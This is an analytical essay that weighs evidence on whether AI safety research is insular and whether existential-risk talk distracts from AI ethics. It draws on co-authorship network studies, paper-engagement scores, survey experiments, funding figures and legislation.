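If AI safety is a closed community, its members should mostly work with one another. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then labelled each author by the keywords in their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author pairs were in the same camp.

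That figure makes each field sound more closed than it is. Roytburg and Miller's separate figures for the two fields imply that for every 100 ties between two safety researchers, there were about 77 between two ethics researchers and 36 between the two fields. Ties within a field therefore made up 177 of 213, or 83%. But safety researchers were involved in only 136 of these ties, and the 36 that led to the other field were more than a quarter of them. For ethics researchers, the share was 36 of 113, or almost a third.

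If people in two camps of similar size chose their co-authors without regard to field, about half of all ties would cross between the camps. The divide is therefore real, but the method probably exaggerates it. When two people write a safety paper together, it counts towards both their records, which makes both more likely to be placed in the safety camp. Also, 51% of these authors had mixed records, with keywords from both lists. Someone with only safety keywords can't have written a paper with someone who had only ethics keywords, because the paper's keywords would count towards both records. Every tie between the camps must therefore involve a mixed author whom the calculation assigned to one side. Sorting the authors into three groups, with the mixed group the largest, would make the divide look much smaller.

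Other results from the same network are also less dramatic than they first appear. Roytburg and Miller could link only 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers through five or fewer ties, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was even lower, at 15.0%, so ethics researchers were about as far from one another as from safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller also warn that communication between the fields depends on a small elite, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two. But the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this dependence comes from the way researchers cluster around a few prolific authors, whatever their field.

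The safety camp here is also much broader than the community that critics have in mind. Its keywords include "existential risk" and "power-seeking", but also "explainability" and "AI robustness". A co-authorship network can show that two groups seldom work together, but not whether they read each other's papers or whether either group keeps the other out.

### Papers that ignore the other field

The comparison of 3,555 papers comes closer to measuring whether researchers read each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how much each paper discussed the other field's positions and how much it combined the two fields' concerns. The model classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 put the two sets of concerns side by side without really connecting them, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 rejected the other side's view outright.

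Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from ordinary specialisation. A paper on wrong training labels, for example, has little reason to discuss the politics of facial recognition. Judging whether 95.4% is unusual would require the same figure for other pairs of neighbouring fields, such as road engineering and urban planning. The scores are also uncertain, because when Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, they at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, which makes the check less independent.

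About 40% of the safety papers mentioned AI ethics at least once, while 25% of the ethics papers mentioned AI safety. Outright rejection of the other field was rare, appearing in 1.48% of ethics papers (about 26) and 0.34% of safety papers (about 6). On this evidence, safety researchers are no more closed to ethics than ethics researchers are to safety.

Separation can still do harm, because the two fields share several problems. Researchers in both study how to explain a model's decisions, how to stop misuse, and why benchmarks often fail to measure what they are meant to. They also study how a system should learn human values, which is the most common topic among the 59 papers that tried to connect the fields. None of those papers dealt with robustness against attackers, although a fifth of the other papers did. Some methods for making a language model less toxic have made it more biased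 against marginalised groups, so safety and fairness teams that work separately may undo each other's work.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Counts of published papers miss much of how a field recruits and persuades people. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied this side of AI safety. According to a summary from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, they argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They say four activities sustain it: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

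These activities reinforce one another. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a student who wants to do good, reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, finds the online forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads papers on the same forums about making the models safer. People like her end up in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they keep spreading the community's ideas. Money has also helped, including from a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, which paid for many projects in 2022 until his exchange went bankrupt.

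A study of this kind can explain how a community grows, which counting papers cannot. But it can't show that the community is unusually closed, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics or any other field in the same depth, and most academic fields have their own meeting places, career networks and prizes.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives more direct evidence that the field is closed to outsiders. Even professional alignment researchers must earn the trust of existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum. David Krueger, who co-wrote ARCHES and *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they didn't know how to write a machine learning paper or were too busy. Many researchers also share funders,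 offices and friends, and sometimes homes.

This closeness harms the science. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't take part in mainstream conferences. Another group has compared work on scheming AI to the attempts to teach apes language about 50 years ago, when enthusiasts read too much into what the animals did. This group wants stricter standards because it takes the danger of scheming seriously.

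Safety researchers have some good reasons for working this way. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI, and overworked computer science reviewers increasingly delegate their reviews to ChatGPT. The field is not closed to newcomers, either. Applications to MATS, one of its main training programmes, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, though the programme now accepts almost as small a share of applicants as Harvard. Transformer's criticism of the field is more credible because most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the field's largest funders, so it has little to gain by making the field look bad.

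The community is close-knit and exposes its work to too little outside criticism, so outsiders have good reason to check its surprising results. But the numbers show that the two fields mostly work separately, not that one shuts the other out.

### The distraction argument

In public, critics most often claim that existential risk draws attention away from present harms. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called the apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The same article adds that the usual list of immediate harms also fits poorer countries badly, and mentions Kenya, where misinformation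 was a serious problem before language models existed.

Swoboda and colleagues turned this complaint into a formal argument so that they could test its premises. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects, and these effects distract people from present harm:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy, where they argue for regulating themselves.
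- It lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. AI executives have a lot of influence over policy, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the danger of their products. Companies also respond to present harm when it threatens their reputation. Google, for instance, withdrew an image generator in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported".

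One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the reasoning, and it is mostly sound. It shows that critics have not proved their case, but not that they are wrong. For example, even if the executives' influence comes mainly from their wealth, it may still grow when they present themselves as the people who understand the danger. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible and that priorities can conflict. Removing biased and toxic material from training data may do a lot to reduce discrimination but very little to prevent loss of control.

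Whether the existential agenda crowds out other risks depends largely on whether the total amount of attention is fixed. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that interest in one of these fields might spill over into the other. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a year about the dangers of AI, 70 on present harm and 30 on extinction, and a widely reported warning then raises the share on extinction to half. If the total stays at 100, articles on present harm fall from 70 to 50. If the warning also increases coverage of AI's dangers overall, and the total rises to 160, articles on present harm rise to 80. Present harm loses coverage only if the total stays below 140.

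Häggström, whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, describes two early studies that suggest attention to AI safety also helps AI ethics. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023, after the open letters about extinction. The other found that people who had first read about AI safety were more willing to support action on AI ethics concerns. He considers neither conclusive. The gains in 2023 could easily have come from the success of ChatGPT, which made every question about AI more prominent.

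Häggström expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but he found that nearly all such demands came from AI ethics. He reads this as a sign that the hostility is one-sided, and it matches the difference in outright rejection that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later found. The demands could also be this lopsided if critics were right that extinction gets most of the attention, since people who already have an audience don't need to ask others to stop talking.

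### What alarming headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different outcomes of AI.

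The table shows the difference between people who read about existential threats and the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, three or four of their 69 hypotheses would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, even if none were true.

| What participants rated | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
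|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in June. A rough calculation from the June figures gives a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distracting effect is unlikely. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

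This is the most careful test of the distraction claim, but it covers only part of what critics fear. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, while real coverage continues for months. They also rated each kind of harm separately, so they could call every harm serious, whereas a newspaper editor with one front page or a minister with one bill to introduce has to choose between them.

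Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want more public pressure for regulation, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people in a lasting way. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, the existential framing is a poor way to build a political movement, but it is also less likely to be distracting the public from present harm.

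### Money and laws

Funding and legislation could both shift even if public opinion does not. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. That is a large sum for a young research field, but it is less than 1% of what investors put into generative AI in 2023 alone. To show that this money crowds out AI ethics, critics would need a comparable total for AI ethics and evidence of what the donors would otherwise have funded. Many of the donors come from effective altruism, which at first focused largely on malaria nets and deworming. If AI safety took their money from another cause, that cause may have been global health rather than AI ethics.

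Researchers' time is easier to divert than donors' money, since a machine learning student can join only one team. The growth in applications to MATS shows that many people want to work on AI safety, but not how many of them would otherwise have studied discrimination or surveillance. Some might have built more powerful models instead.

Critics have some evidence that the existential agenda has influenced lawmaking. Bareis and colleagues note that the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023, and that Bengio later chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also cite a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, partly because it did not cover smaller, specialised systems that might be just as disruptive.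 Swoboda and colleagues point out that in the same year he signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content.

Other laws also cover both kinds of harm. Besides its rules on systemic risk, the EU's AI Act bans social scoring and sets duties for AI used in hiring, credit and policing. The American executive order of 2023 also addressed bias, fraud and job losses, so President Trump ended both kinds of protection when he revoked it. This fits the argument in Häggström's essay that the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety makes little sense without considering a third group, people who want AI to develop as fast as possible. A government that listens to them may do less about both kinds of risk.

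A law has little effect without people to enforce it. A government might pass a rule on hiring software and then assign most of its AI specialists to testing models for dangerous capabilities, leaving few to enforce the rule. Critics could support their case by comparing how staff, budgets and parliamentary time changed after 2023 with the changes in countries where extinction got less attention.

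Without such figures, the claim about attention has much less support than the claims about narrow research and a closed community. The best evidence on public opinion counts against it. The laws passed so far do not suggest that legislators have had to choose between the two kinds of harm. It is still unclear whether AI ethics has lost money or talent.
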